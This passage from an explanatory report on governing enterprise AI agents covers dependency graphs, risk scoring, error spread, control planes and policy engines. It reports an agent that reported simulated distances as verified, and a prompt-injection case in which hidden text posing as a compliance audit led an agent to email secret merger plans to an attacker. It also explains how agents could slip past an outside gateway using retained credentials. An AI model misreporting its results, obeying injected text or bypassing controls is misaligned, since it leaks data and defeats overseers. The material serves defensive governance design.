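AgentFlow also draws one graph per program. If the insurer's Letter agent were a separate program from the other four, one graph would show Document writing the claim file and another would show Letter reading it. The dangerous route would show up only after someone had recognised that both graphs contain the same file. The same matching problem arises when one agent has several names.

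### Bills of materials for agents

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Companies already collect these lists for software so that they can look up which programs contain a library when it turns out to have a flaw. Versions for AI add models and datasets. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that what an agent is allowed to do is the most important fact about it, and that these lists omit it. The paper proposes another document that ties the inventory to the agent's authority.

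Composition edges provide part of this. Wang, Hou and colleagues used AgentFlow to generate bills of materials for 100 projects and compared them with the output of three existing tools. AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or links. Drako's found agents and tools but did not connect them, and Cisco's found 22 links, nearly all between an agent and its model.

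The insurer can use the links to find out which agents can send email, or which would break if a provider withdrew a certain model, but not how much an agent may spend. A link between Payment and the bank transfer tool is the same whether the limit is $500 or $5 million, so the bill also needs the permissions from the registry.

### Drawing the graph from traces

The other way to draw a graph is from traces, the linked records of the steps, tool calls and delegations in each task. A trace begins as a chronological list. Suppose Document updated the claim file at 17:40 and Letter sent an email at 18:02. The order alone does not show whether the update affected the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from execution graphs, which show what depended on what.

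*AgentTrails* (2026) describes a tool that makes the conversion. It draws an arrow between two steps when the later one used an item that the earlier one produced. A language model then suggests corrections to the draft, including links that exact matching missed. The tool keeps the exact matches separate from the model's edits, so a reviewer can decide how far to trust each arrow. It can also merge the graphs of many tasks into one.

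A graph drawn from traces shows what happened, and it can include agents whose code the company has never seen, provided they leave records. It omits anything that has not happened yet, so if Payment has a second route to the bank for days when the usual system is down, the graph will not show that route until the first such day.

Comparing the two graphs is useful because each can correct the other. If a connection appears in the code but not in a year of traces, the company may be able to remove that permission, after checking that it isn't there for emergencies. Connections that appear only in the traces need explaining sooner. For example, agents may have started passing work through a folder that nobody meant them to share.

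Software can also prevent unplanned connections. *WeaveMX* (Lukasiewycz, 2026) describes a system that requires every agent to declare the files it may read and write, then checks its reads and writes against that declaration. The paper's formal model includes a short proof that every connection in a run then corresponds to one in the design.

In the same model, a design can contain a loop, but the record of a run cannot. In one of Lukasiewycz's examples, a writer agent drafts an encyclopedia article for children, and a fact checker sends back corrections. The design contains a loop: writer → draft → fact checker → corrections → writer. The record of a run has none, because the second draft is a different item from the first. Lukasiewycz proves this by giving each version of a file the time it appeared, and each agent's turn the midpoint between its start and finish. Every arrow then points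 from an earlier time to a later one, so no route can return to where it began.

### Spreading risk scores over the graph

A blast radius treats all the agents inside it alike. Some writers go further and put numbers on the nodes. *Recursive Governance* proposes a scheme for banks, which starts by scoring each agent alone:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of a wrong output, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total weight of the agent's tools, capped at 20. Weights range from 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above go into the top tier, and those below 15.2 go into the lowest.

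When an agent fails its tests, the score of every agent downstream rises:

Rᶜ = R + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

The scheme blocks any agent that has a failed or blocked agent upstream, whatever its score. The score only indicates severity. If the insurer's Document agent fails, the results are as follows:

| Agent | Failed upstream | Blocked upstream | Points added | Status |
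|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0 | 0 | 0 | Running |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 15 | Blocked |
| Payment | 1 | 1 | 20 | Blocked |
| Letter | 1 | 0 | 15 | Blocked |

If the claim file is missing from the map, Letter gains no points and keeps emailing claimants from a failed agent's notes. This omission is likely because the scheme uses the connections listed in each agent's configuration, and Letter's developers may not think of reading a file as depending on Document.

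*Recursive Governance* illustrates the method with a simulated bank of 17 agents and 15 connections. When the agent that directs trade execution fails, six others are blocked and ten keep running. One of the blocked agents sends alerts when traders breach their limits. It has a healthy agent upstream, but it also depends on a position monitor that takes data from the failed agent, so its score rises from 16.4 to 36.4.

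The simulation illustrates the rule but cannot show whether it works well. The rule blocks everything downstream of a failure, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the six blocked agents follow from the connections they drew. They also chose the agents, the failure and the penalties of 15 and 5. The blocked agents include the bank's position monitor and its limit alerts, so the bank would lose both just when its trading agent went wrong. Before adopting automatic blocking, a company should check which of its safeguards the blocking could disable.

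The basic score also has a weakness. An agent that needs approval for every action has A = 1, so its score cannot exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is in the lowest tier. The insurer's Payment agent could be in that tier however much money it moves. Because the scheme gives the lowest tier the lightest tests, safety would then depend on the person who approves the payments.

Loops cause further trouble because the method requires a graph without them. Suppose Fraud can return a claim to Document with a question. Fraud's blast radius grows from one agent to three, since it can now reach Document and Letter as well as Payment. Document and Fraud are also upstream of each other, so each could keep the other blocked long after the original fault has gone. The insurer could avoid this by tracing forward only from failed agents, which works on any graph. Loops are common in practice. For example,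 a supervisor agent sends a task to each specialist and receives an answer, so information flows both ways.

*Recursive Governance* removes loops by making a separate copy of the agent for each round, up to a fixed limit, and linking the copies forward in time. However, the copies distort the scores. With a limit of ten rounds, the formula as written could count one failed agent ten times and add 150 points instead of 15.

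### How errors spread in experiments

The formula also assumes that problems get worse with distance, since every blocked agent on the path adds five points. Errors might equally fade as later agents notice them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this by planting errors in six arrangements of agents, including a line, a debate and a hierarchy. The agents ran on three open-weight Qwen models and answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles.

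When the planted error was in the input shared by all the agents, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The strongest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. It seems that agents can often compensate for an error given to one of them, but not for an error in the input they all use.

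The insurer therefore has reason to check the claim file more carefully as more agents rely on it. *Recursive Governance* cannot easily represent this, because only agents can fail in its graph.

Yu and colleagues also offer a way to replace hand-chosen penalties with estimates. They run each task with and without the planted error, compare each agent's inputs and outputs, and estimate how much of the error the agent passes on. They then multiply the estimates along each route and add the results across routes. If Document passed on 0.9 of an error and Letter 0.8, their route would carry 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of it to the claimant. If Fraud passed on 0.3 and Payment 0.5, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 would reach the bank. The full method uses matrices because it tracks four kinds of error that can turn into one another.

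The predicted ranking of test conditions by how far errors spread had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the workflow's structure. The predicted amounts were less reliable, with an average error of more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates. A company could take that many measurements for its most important agents, though it would probably have to repeat them whenever a model changed. All of these results come from question-answering tasks, and one of the models got only about a third of the questions right even without planted errors. Agents on stronger models may correct more errors.

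The number of sources that repeat an error also matters. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that plants a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counts how many others adopt it. In chains, the statement advances one agent at a time. When an agent receives it from several others, each exposure raises the chance that the agent will adopt it. In a simplified version of the paper's model, if an agent has a 30 percent chance of adopting the statement after one exposure, it has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, after three.

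Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied naturally occurring errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, drawn from public collections. In the main collection, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, it passed through a median of five steps before the failure became visible. Often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the belief then shaped an action.

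In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the results as verified. A problem was flagged in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents usually changed their next action without correcting the assumption behind it.

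These results look bleaker than those of Yu and colleagues, but they cover only runs that failed. They leave out errors that agents caught in time, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents correct each other. A language model did the annotation, and in the runs that also had a human label, it placed the origin of the error within one step of that label 59 percent of the time, although the label marked a slightly different thing. The tasks ran in sandboxes, and almost none of the agents touched a system that anyone else used.

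Wang, Wen and colleagues also found a failure that would not appear on a graph showing only agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the software that runs the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An orchestration graph therefore needs a node for this software, at least if the software can send output itself.

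### What practitioners want from a map

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026), who work for the governance software company Credo AI, interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees wanted to see what an agent can do directly, which agents and tools it connects to two or three steps away, and what a failure would affect. One asked for a way to click into each agent and see its relationships.

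The case for graphs rests on the paper's ten interviews, because its survey figures cover other topics, such as automated safeguards, which 80 percent of the executives rated critical or highly critical. Nearly all the practitioners agreed that an inventory has to come first, which fits the difficulty of drawing a complete graph.

Interviewees also worried about inherited permissions, a weakness much like the one that let the HR agent reveal a colleague's salary. An employee might share an agent that can read patients' records with a colleague who isn't allowed to see them. AgentFlow's graph would not show the colleague's access, because its six types of node don't include people or credentials. To show it, a company has to add users and their permissions from its login systems.

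### Links into other organisations

Another fear in the interviews was that a company's agent might deal with a supplier's agent that has access to a fourth or fifth party nobody authorised. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may govern them all, several may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them. The company controls less of the graph in each successive case. It can redesign a link between two of its own agents, but it has to negotiate a link to a partner's agent, and it may have no agreement at all with an agent on the open internet.

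A company can cross these boundaries without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes when a customer starts using an agent. Suppose one of the insurer's claimants has a personal agent that reads and answers email. On the insurer's map, Letter affects no other agent. Adding the claimant's agent creates the route Letter → claimant's agent → Intake → Document → Fraud → Payment, so Letter can affect all four of the insurer's other agents. The route through the claim file closes a loop, and the two sides could write to each other all night without anyone reading the messages. Human claimants also answer letters, but slowly enough for someone to notice a problem.

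The insurer can record the messages that cross the boundary, but it cannot see the other agent's model, instructions, memory or tools, or whether the agent passes the messages on. It also cannot compare the agent's definition with a registered hash, and its only control over the agent is to refuse its messages. To be cautious, the insurer can draw the outside party as a single node that may send whatever it receives along any of its other connections. This may overstate the blast radius, but the insurer has no evidence for a smaller one.

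A company can sometimes remove links more easily than it can understand them. MSD, for example, keeps each vendor's agent inside that vendor's product by default, so it has fewer arrows to trace. Agents that vendors run on a company's behalf are harder to place on the graph. Reid and colleagues treat such an agent as part of the customer's own system, which the customer and the vendor deploy jointly. But as APRA warned, the customer often cannot see inside the agent, so it is responsible for a node whose composition edges it cannot draw.

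## What does an agentic control plane contain, and where should it sit?

The insurer's map shows a route from a stranger's email to the letters its agents send, with no control along the way. To add one, the insurer needs software that can recognise the Letter agent, hold its email, apply a rule and record the result. Vendors call this software an agentic control plane, but they disagree about what belongs in it and who should run it.

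### How the definitions differ

Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* divides agent software into three planes by purpose. Developers use the build plane to make agents. The orchestration plane fits agents into business processes and routes work among them. The control plane supervises all the agents, whoever made them. Forrester says the control plane "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures" agents from many vendors, so its definition overlaps with that of the orchestration plane. The two also overlap in IBM's procurement example, where the control plane puts the agents' steps in order. *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, by the industry analyst Dunlap (2026), separates them more firmly. In that account, an orchestration framework coordinates agents, and a control plane governs them whatever framework they use. This narrower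 definition of a control plane is more useful to a company that may want to replace its control plane or its orchestration framework separately.

Oswal and Cadeddu start from a single action and ask what a company has to know in order to permit it, and to prove later what happened. They arrive at five "primitives":

- **Discovery:** does the company know that this agent exists?
- **Identity:** can the agent prove what it is?
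- **Governance:** may it take this action?
- **Attestation:** what happened, in a form that an outsider can check?
- **Supply chain:** what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

They argue that none of the five can replace another. An identity check cannot replace discovery because it only works on agents that present themselves. If someone has tampered with a library that an agent depends on, the agent can still log in correctly, request only permitted actions and leave accurate records, so only the supply chain check would catch the tampering. They do not claim that the list is complete, and it omits what agents cost.

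Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, focuses more on where enforcement happens. A reasoning plane decides on each action based on the whole chain of delegation and what the agent has already done. Four other planes carry out the decision using tools that most companies already own. The network plane controls which systems can communicate, and the identity plane issues credentials. The endpoint plane checks the machine or container where the action will run, and the data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve. The term "data plane" is confusing here because it refers to one of the controls, not the layer where the agents do their work.

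Some definitions of a control plane cover more than an agent's actions. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists seven domains, three of which concern the information an agent relies on: what it may retrieve, what it remembers, and whether its sources are current. In one example, a customer support agent may retrieve a policy that the company has since replaced. If the agent follows the old policy perfectly, a system that checks only its actions might find nothing wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) lists seven functions, including one called "budget and breaker".

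### Eight components

Many of these differences are differences of naming. The definitions can be reduced to eight components:

| Component | What it does | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Records each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and status | Inventory (Forrester); discovery (Oswal and Cadeddu) |
| Identity | Proves which agent is calling | |
| Policy engine | Decides whether a proposed action may go ahead | Governance (Oswal and Cadeddu); reasoning plane (Tallam) |
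| Gateway | Holds each call until there is a decision, then forwards or refuses it | Enforcement (Darapaneni and colleagues) |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Follows what agents do and how well they do it | Observability |
| Spending limits | Cap what an agent may use or spend | Budget (Darapaneni and colleagues) |
| Halt | Stops an agent that is already running | Kill switch; breaker |
| Records | Preserve decisions and actions for later inspection | Attestation (Oswal and Cadeddu) |

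The registry, which holds the hash of each agent's definition, covers most of the supply chain question. Sure expects most companies to assemble the eight components from cloud services, identity providers, policy engines and monitoring tools, some of which they will already have.

### One tool call, from start to finish

Suppose Letter is about to email a claimant that the insurer will pay $4,000. The steps below add a gateway, a spending limit and monitoring to the ones Oswal and Cadeddu describe for an email in their own system.

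1. **Registry and identity.** When Letter's container starts, it receives a short-lived credential tied to its registry entry.
2. **The request.** The model chooses the email tool and writes the recipient, subject and body. Nobody could have listed this particular email in advance.
3. **Gateway.** The gateway receives the call, identifies Letter by its credential and holds the email.
4. **Halt.** The control plane looks up whether anyone has stopped Letter. It does this on every request, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action, without waiting for the credential to expire.
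5. **Spending limit.** It checks whether Letter has used up its allowance for the day.
6. **Policy engine.** The engine compares the action and its details with the insurer's rules. If no rule permits the email, the engine refuses it.
7. **Records.** The control plane stores the decision, whichever way it went.
8. **Delivery.** If the engine approved the email, the gateway passes it to the mail system. Otherwise Letter receives a refusal.
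9. **Monitoring.** The mail system's reply returns to Letter through the gateway, and the call joins the trace of the task. A sudden jump in the number of letters would show up here.

In Oswal and Cadeddu's version, the agent asks the control plane for permission and then "proceeds or does not". This relies partly on the agent's own code to comply with the answer. If Letter holds a password for the mail system, its code can still send the email after a refusal. A gateway is safer if it alone holds the password, because Letter then has no other way to send mail.

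The control plane could also intervene earlier. Tallam identifies seven points where it can do so: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the details of the call, commits the action, and receives the result, and when the system seals the record. Most existing systems intervene when the agent commits the action, because that is when the call reaches another system's API. It is also the last point at which the control plane can refuse an action without anything having to be undone.

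Tallam considers the plan the most powerful place to intervene. If Letter plans to read the claim file and then write to an address outside the company, a check on the plan can catch the combination before either step happens. However, most of today's agent software has no explicit place to attach such a check. A control plane that runs outside that software may therefore have no access to the plan, which matters for the dispute over where to put it.

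### What current products do

Microsoft introduced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents" in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and released it to commercial customers in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Its components are spread over several older products. According to Microsoft's overview, the registry is in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Entra gives agents their identities, Purview applies data protection rules and audits activity, and Defender detects threats. According to Microsoft's guide to connecting existing agents, agents built with its main agent-building tools join automatically, but customers have to connect agents built elsewhere.

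Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November 2026. Microsoft was also giving Entra identities to agents on eleven outside platforms, including those of Amazon, Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and expected to finish in December. These identities let customers apply supported access rules to outside agents and revoke their access.

Registration does not guarantee that Microsoft's tools can monitor what an agent is doing. Microsoft's list of partner agents has separate columns for "registered" and "observable". *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists the agents that Defender can monitor, and the only non-Microsoft cloud agents on it are those built with the Agent 365 developer kit. An agent imported from Google may therefore appear in the registry while the security team sees little or nothing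 of its activity. The 50 million figure counts registry entries, and an unknown share of those agents are under much weaker control than the rest.

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reported in October that new Microsoft features would assess each agent's risk and could block it from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down. The continuously updated risk rating reached preview in November, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that preview features are not meant for production use.

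Other large suppliers offer similar sets of components:

| Product | What it includes | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Registry, gateway, agent identities, policy enforcement, monitoring | Sure |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A place to run agents, memory, gateway, identity, monitoring | Sure |
| ServiceNow's AI Control Tower | Governance of agents, models and actions from any vendor | Dunlap |
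| IBM's watsonx Orchestrate | Policy enforcement for IBM's agents and for agents built with LangGraph, Langflow or A2A | Dunlap |

A buyer should check which parts of a control plane have been built. Salesforce launched its AI Control Plane on 10 September 2026 as part of a package with six governance capabilities. According to Cross (2026), in *Salesforce AI Harness Launches With Features Still Missing*, Salesforce had yet to build two of the six, and the full rollout will begin no earlier than February 2027. According to LeMagIT's *Boomi lance lui aussi sa couche de contrôle des agents IA* (2026), the Agent Control Plane from Boomi, which sells integration software, also combines existing features with ones still in development.

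The market is also crowded, and its vocabulary is unsettled. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a buyer's guide published in November, covers 46 families of products for governing AI. Gartner calls its category "AI agent management platforms", according to *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Abdo and Smith, 2026), published the same month. Microsoft was by then calling Agent 365 "the observability platform for AI", although the product had more controls than when Microsoft called it "the control plane".

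### The case for an independent layer

A large company's sales team might build its agents in Salesforce, its data team in Databricks and its developers in Amazon Bedrock. If the legal department decides that no agent may send customers' personal data abroad, someone has to write that rule separately in each system and keep the three versions consistent as the vendors change their products. With a layer above all three systems, the company would have to write the rule only once.

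Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. They work for SuperAgentX AI, which has an interest in the answer. They say governance rules are usually buried in application code or tied to one agent framework, so companies duplicate the logic and enforce it inconsistently. Their design translates events from every platform into one format that records who is acting, what action they propose, what it affects, and in what context. Letter's email would have the same format whether Letter ran on Amazon's platform or Google's, so the same rule could apply in both cases.

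The other argument is that whoever runs an agent should not be the only one checking it. Forrester argues that oversight must sit outside the software that runs the agent, so that it still works if that software fails. It compares this with Airbnb, where independent safeguards halt an experiment if its measurements go wrong, and with JPMorgan, where a separate group validates the models that product teams build. Oswal and Cadeddu object to checks inside the agent's own program because whatever crashes or corrupts the program can also disable the check, and because the team under pressure to release the agent can edit the check.

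These are good arguments for separating duties, but they don't settle which vendor to use. JPMorgan's reviewers are independent because they don't report to the product teams, no matter who supplied their software. A bank could use Microsoft's control plane to govern Microsoft's agents and still have its risk department write the rules. If the insurer bought a control plane from a specialist but let Letter's developers administer it, the developers would still be checking their own work.

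The main sellers of cross-vendor control planes aren't neutral. IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow all sell their own agents, so each offers to supervise its own products alongside its competitors'. A customer who wants an outside check on the vendor as well as on the agents must use a firm that sells no agents, or keep control of the rules and records itself.

### The case for building it in

The platform that runs an agent has information that an outside layer lacks. Akuity sells software for releasing new versions of programs. Akuity's *The Agentic Control Plane for Enterprise Software Delivery* (2026) argues that because Akuity runs the release process, it can use release history and server health, which "other tools never see". Suppose an agent asks to release version 4.2 of a payments program. An outside gateway can check whether the agent has permission, but the release system also has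 a record that version 4.1 failed an hour ago on the same servers. Akuity's page advertises a webinar, but the reasoning applies to other products, and Tallam's point about plans strengthens it.

A built-in control plane can also block calls more reliably. If the platform carries out every tool call for its agents, they have no other way to make one, provided the platform does not let them run unrestricted code. An outside layer can stop only the calls that pass through it, and an agent can bypass it using any password or open network connection it still has. Raghav and colleagues describe Arbiter-K, a research system that takes the built-in approach to its limit. It places a component with fixed rules between the language model and any operation that affects the outside world, so enforcement is part of how the agent runs.

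A platform also doesn't have to search for the agents built on it. Agents built with Microsoft's tools are in Microsoft's registry from the start, while an independent layer's registry starts empty and someone has to connect each source. Built-in controls would suit a company like MSD, which by default keeps each vendor's agent within the product that vendor's controls cover.

In July 2026 Dunlap classed IBM, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Boomi as cross-vendor, and Microsoft and Oracle as keeping governance inside their own platforms. The two groups have since moved closer together. Microsoft's eleven outside platforms include Oracle's, and on 10 November IBM and Microsoft launched a joint product that puts more than 6,000 ready-made IBM agents under Microsoft's security and governance tools (Cross, 2026, *IBM and Microsoft Launch Governed Enterprise AI Agents*).

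A company could also keep its registry, rules and records outside any vendor's platform and rely on each platform to do the blocking. This follows the idea behind Tallam's architecture, which makes each decision in one place and leaves enforcement to tools already close to the action. It would combine the consistency of one set of rules with the surer enforcement of the built-in approach, but it works only if the platform will consult an outside policy engine before acting. The AuthZEN standard covers the format of these requests, but a vendor still has to support it. This division seems best for a large company with agents on many platforms. A smaller company with nearly all its agents on one platform probably gains little from a separate layer.

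### What missing standards do to the independent layer

Suppose the insurer's agents run on several platforms, and after unusual activity over a weekend it wants to cut one agent's daily spending limit from $500 to $100. An independent control plane has to track what the agent did, identify it as the same agent on every platform, and pass on the new limit. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) finds a gap in the standards for each of these tasks.

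OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about what software is doing, comes closest to providing a common record of agents' activity. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, tool calls and the creation of agents. In early 2026 they were still experimental, so adopters could expect changes. They did not cover the business policy that applied to an action or provide a way to connect one agent's activity across orchestration systems.

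Forrester considers identity the most consequential gap. An agent is a combination of model, tools, permissions and spending limit, and no mature standard keeps a description of that combination attached to the agent from development into daily use. A2A lets agents publish descriptions of what they can do, but neither A2A nor MCP was designed to keep this kind of record. Microsoft's Entra registry comes closer, though it works inside Microsoft's identity system.

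The last gap is the lack of a shared format for three kinds of message: new limits sent from a control plane to a platform, warnings sent from a platform that an agent is behaving oddly, and descriptions sent from a development tool of what a new agent will be able to do. With eleven platforms, someone has to write 33 translations and repair them whenever a platform changes. The seller of the control plane may do this work, but the customer then depends on the seller's choices about which platforms to support and how well.

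Microsoft's documentation for an early version of its connections shows how little control they may provide. To connect Google's Vertex AI, a customer could create an account with just three permissions: to list agents, read their details and delete them. With those permissions, an administrator who saw that an agent was overspending could delete it, but could not pause it or lower its limit. On supported platforms, the identities that Microsoft is now rolling out should let administrators revoke an agent's access without deleting the agent.

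Forrester also polled 47 vendors in late February 2026. Of them, 92 percent had put a named manager or team in charge of agent governance, but only 40 percent had customers explicitly asking for a control plane or an equivalent. Vendors that answer such a poll are probably already interested in the category, so 40 percent may overstate demand at the time. Vendors were preparing for a market that most of their customers had not yet asked for, which may help explain why they launched unfinished products.

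### What a control plane costs

Checking an action delays it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each checked action waits while a message travels to the control plane and back, the policy engine decides, and the system stores a record. The decision is the quick part, taking less than 0.01 milliseconds in Tallam's prototype. Tallam expects the enforcement tools to be much slower. Network controls respond in under a millisecond and identity systems in tens of milliseconds, but checking individual records against detailed data classifications can take seconds.

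For a task with 40 tool calls, an extra 50 milliseconds per call adds two seconds, which few people would notice. A two-second data check on every call would add 80 seconds, which is acceptable for a report that runs overnight but not for an agent talking to a customer. Tallam would let less sensitive actions go ahead while the slower checks finish, and reverse any action that fails its check. This works better for a change to a database record than for an email, which nobody can reliably take back.

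Signing records also delays requests. Oswal and Cadeddu link each signed record to the one before it, so requests have to wait while the system signs the records in order. The system could instead answer as soon as a record is safely in the queue and sign it a moment later, but until then the record would lack its protection against tampering. They therefore advise companies to treat the change as a decision about security as well as speed.

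Both designs refuse actions by default when the control plane is unavailable. A control plane that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and during those hours every agent that depends on it stops. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this because a control that lets everything through when it fails gives no protection during a failure. An attacker could also escape such a control by knocking it offline. The control plane therefore has to be as reliable as the most important agent it governs. If the insurer's Payment agent has to work on public holidays, the team that repairs the control plane must be available on those days too.

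Connecting agents also takes work. Oswal and Cadeddu compared two agents that did the same job, and the governed one needed several times as much code. Most of that code was reusable, so they expect the tenth agent to cost a small fraction of what the first did, though they give no exact figures. They concede that simpler checks inside the agent's program are enough if the agent has a few fixed actions, deals with nobody outside the company and will never have to prove its conduct to a third party. Many internal assistants probably fit that description.

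A company becomes more dependent on its control plane supplier over time. Dunlap observes that vendors have generally accepted MCP and A2A as common protocols but kept the control planes above them proprietary. After a few years, a company's agents may have identities issued by one vendor, rules written in that vendor's format and a history kept in its storage. To replace the control plane, the company would have to redo all three while the agents keep working. The supplier also decides which functions cost extra. Scalzi notes that some of Microsoft's monitoring features may require an Agent 365 add-on or a broader licence.

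### Protecting the control plane itself

A control plane brings together authority that a company used to keep in separate places. Microsoft's instructions for connecting Amazon Bedrock called for an access key with permission to list, inspect, run and delete agents. The connection to Databricks needed administrator access to the workspace. Someone who stole the stored keys could delete agents on both platforms, and run those on Amazon's, without breaking into either.

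Microsoft has since begun to offer connections without stored keys for some platforms, in preview. This leaves attackers no stored keys to steal, but anyone who takes over an administrator's account in the control plane can still use the connections. Narrower permissions would reduce the damage further, since a registry doesn't need permission to run agents in order to list them.

An attacker with access to the policy engine could do more harm by changing a rule than by deleting agents, which attracts attention. If the attacker changed a rule so that Letter could send attachments to any address, Letter's emails would appear in the log as permitted. The insurer can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each rule change. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of an action's definition permanently, and each record points to the version that applied, so an investigator can see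 what an action meant at the time even if someone has since redefined it.

The control plane can also become a store of sensitive information. The policy engine has to see some of a letter's details to judge it, and refusing anything not expressly permitted does not limit how many it sees. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an administrator can make another field visible to the engine without causing any refusals, so nothing signals the change. The insurer might discover much later that its control plane had been receiving claimants' medical details. For many rules, the engine would need only the recipient's address and the amount offered.

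Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane runs its own agents, for example to deliver records to customers' security systems. They say that in many products, such internal programs have broad privileges and operate outside the controls the vendor sells. In their system, internal agents must obtain credentials, request authorisation and leave records like any other agent, and the same switch can stop them. The system reserves some actions for internal agents and checks the identity on the connection, so a customer's agent cannot gain access by using an internal action's name. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that applying a control to internal agents does not correct flaws in the control itself.

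Like the discovery process, the control plane needs regular tests. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, a component meant to check the integrity of the records checked nothing for fifty days, but its status showed as ready because it had produced no errors. A company can guard against this by having a test agent attempt a forbidden action every hour and sounding an alarm if the attempt succeeds or if no refusal appears in the records.

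## How does a policy engine decide whether an action may go ahead?

A policy engine checks a proposed action against the company's rules before the action takes effect. Many checks are easy. For example, if the insurer's Letter agent never needs to delete a claim, one rule can block every deletion. Checks are harder when the company permits each step on its own but not the combination.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to read an overview written for a partner company, then an internal report on third-quarter finances, and then to email a summary of both to Tom, an outside contact. The agent is allowed to read both documents and to email Tom, but the summary would send confidential figures outside the company. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the employee may have forgotten that the report is internal.

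### Why prompts and permissions fall short

The easiest remedy is to write the rule into the agent's standing instructions. That makes the email less likely, but nothing blocks it if the agent proposes it anyway. Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, tested five models on 60 risky office tasks of this kind. When the prompt urged them to get things done, the models broke the company's policy in 286 of 300 runs (95.3 percent). When the prompt also set out the general rules, they broke it in 122 (40.7 percent). Even with those rules, the best model broke the policy in a quarter of its runs and the worst in 85 percent.

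The trouble was partly that the models had the rules but not the facts needed to apply them, since nothing in the quarterly report marked it as internal. Other text the agent reads can also outweigh the rules in its prompt. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, not to leak data, then asked it to summarise a document. Hidden text in the document presented a leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker.

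Access control prevents actions, but most systems ignore what the agent did earlier. Removing the agent's permission to email outsiders would stop the leak and also block every legitimate message to Tom.

### Scoring a proposed action

The model of Kaptein and colleagues makes the history part of the decision. Each policy is a function of four inputs:

π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → a score from 0 to 1

| Input | Meaning | Example for the Letter agent |
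|---|---|---|
| A | The agent and its registry entry | Letter, with its owner, purpose and risk classification |
| Pᵢ | The path so far | 20 steps, including reading a claim |
| s\* | The proposed action | An email to the claimant |
| Σ | Facts shared across the fleet | The claim contained data of sensitivity 3 out of 5 |

The score is the probability that the action would violate that policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. Prompts are outside the model because they influence what the agent proposes but don't evaluate it.

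Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same score. An auditor with the recorded inputs can then recompute a decision months later. If a second language model did the scoring, it might block an email on Monday and allow an identical one on Tuesday.

The engine can keep a short summary of each task so that it doesn't have to reread the whole path before every step. The summary records the highest sensitivity of any data read, the number of steps taken and whether a person has approved anything. Some policies, such as the rule that every agent must have a registered owner, depend only on the agent, so the engine needs to check them only once. *SARC* (2026), a related framework, starts from the individual rule and works out where in the agent's loop a company can enforce it.

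Suppose two policies apply to Letter's email:

- **The data policy** returns 0 unless the action sends something outside the company. If it does, the policy divides the highest sensitivity of the data read by the top of the scale: 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.
- **The step policy** divides the number of steps taken by the maximum allowed: 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2.

To combine the scores, the engine multiplies the chances that the action complies with each policy, and subtracts the result from 1:

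v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

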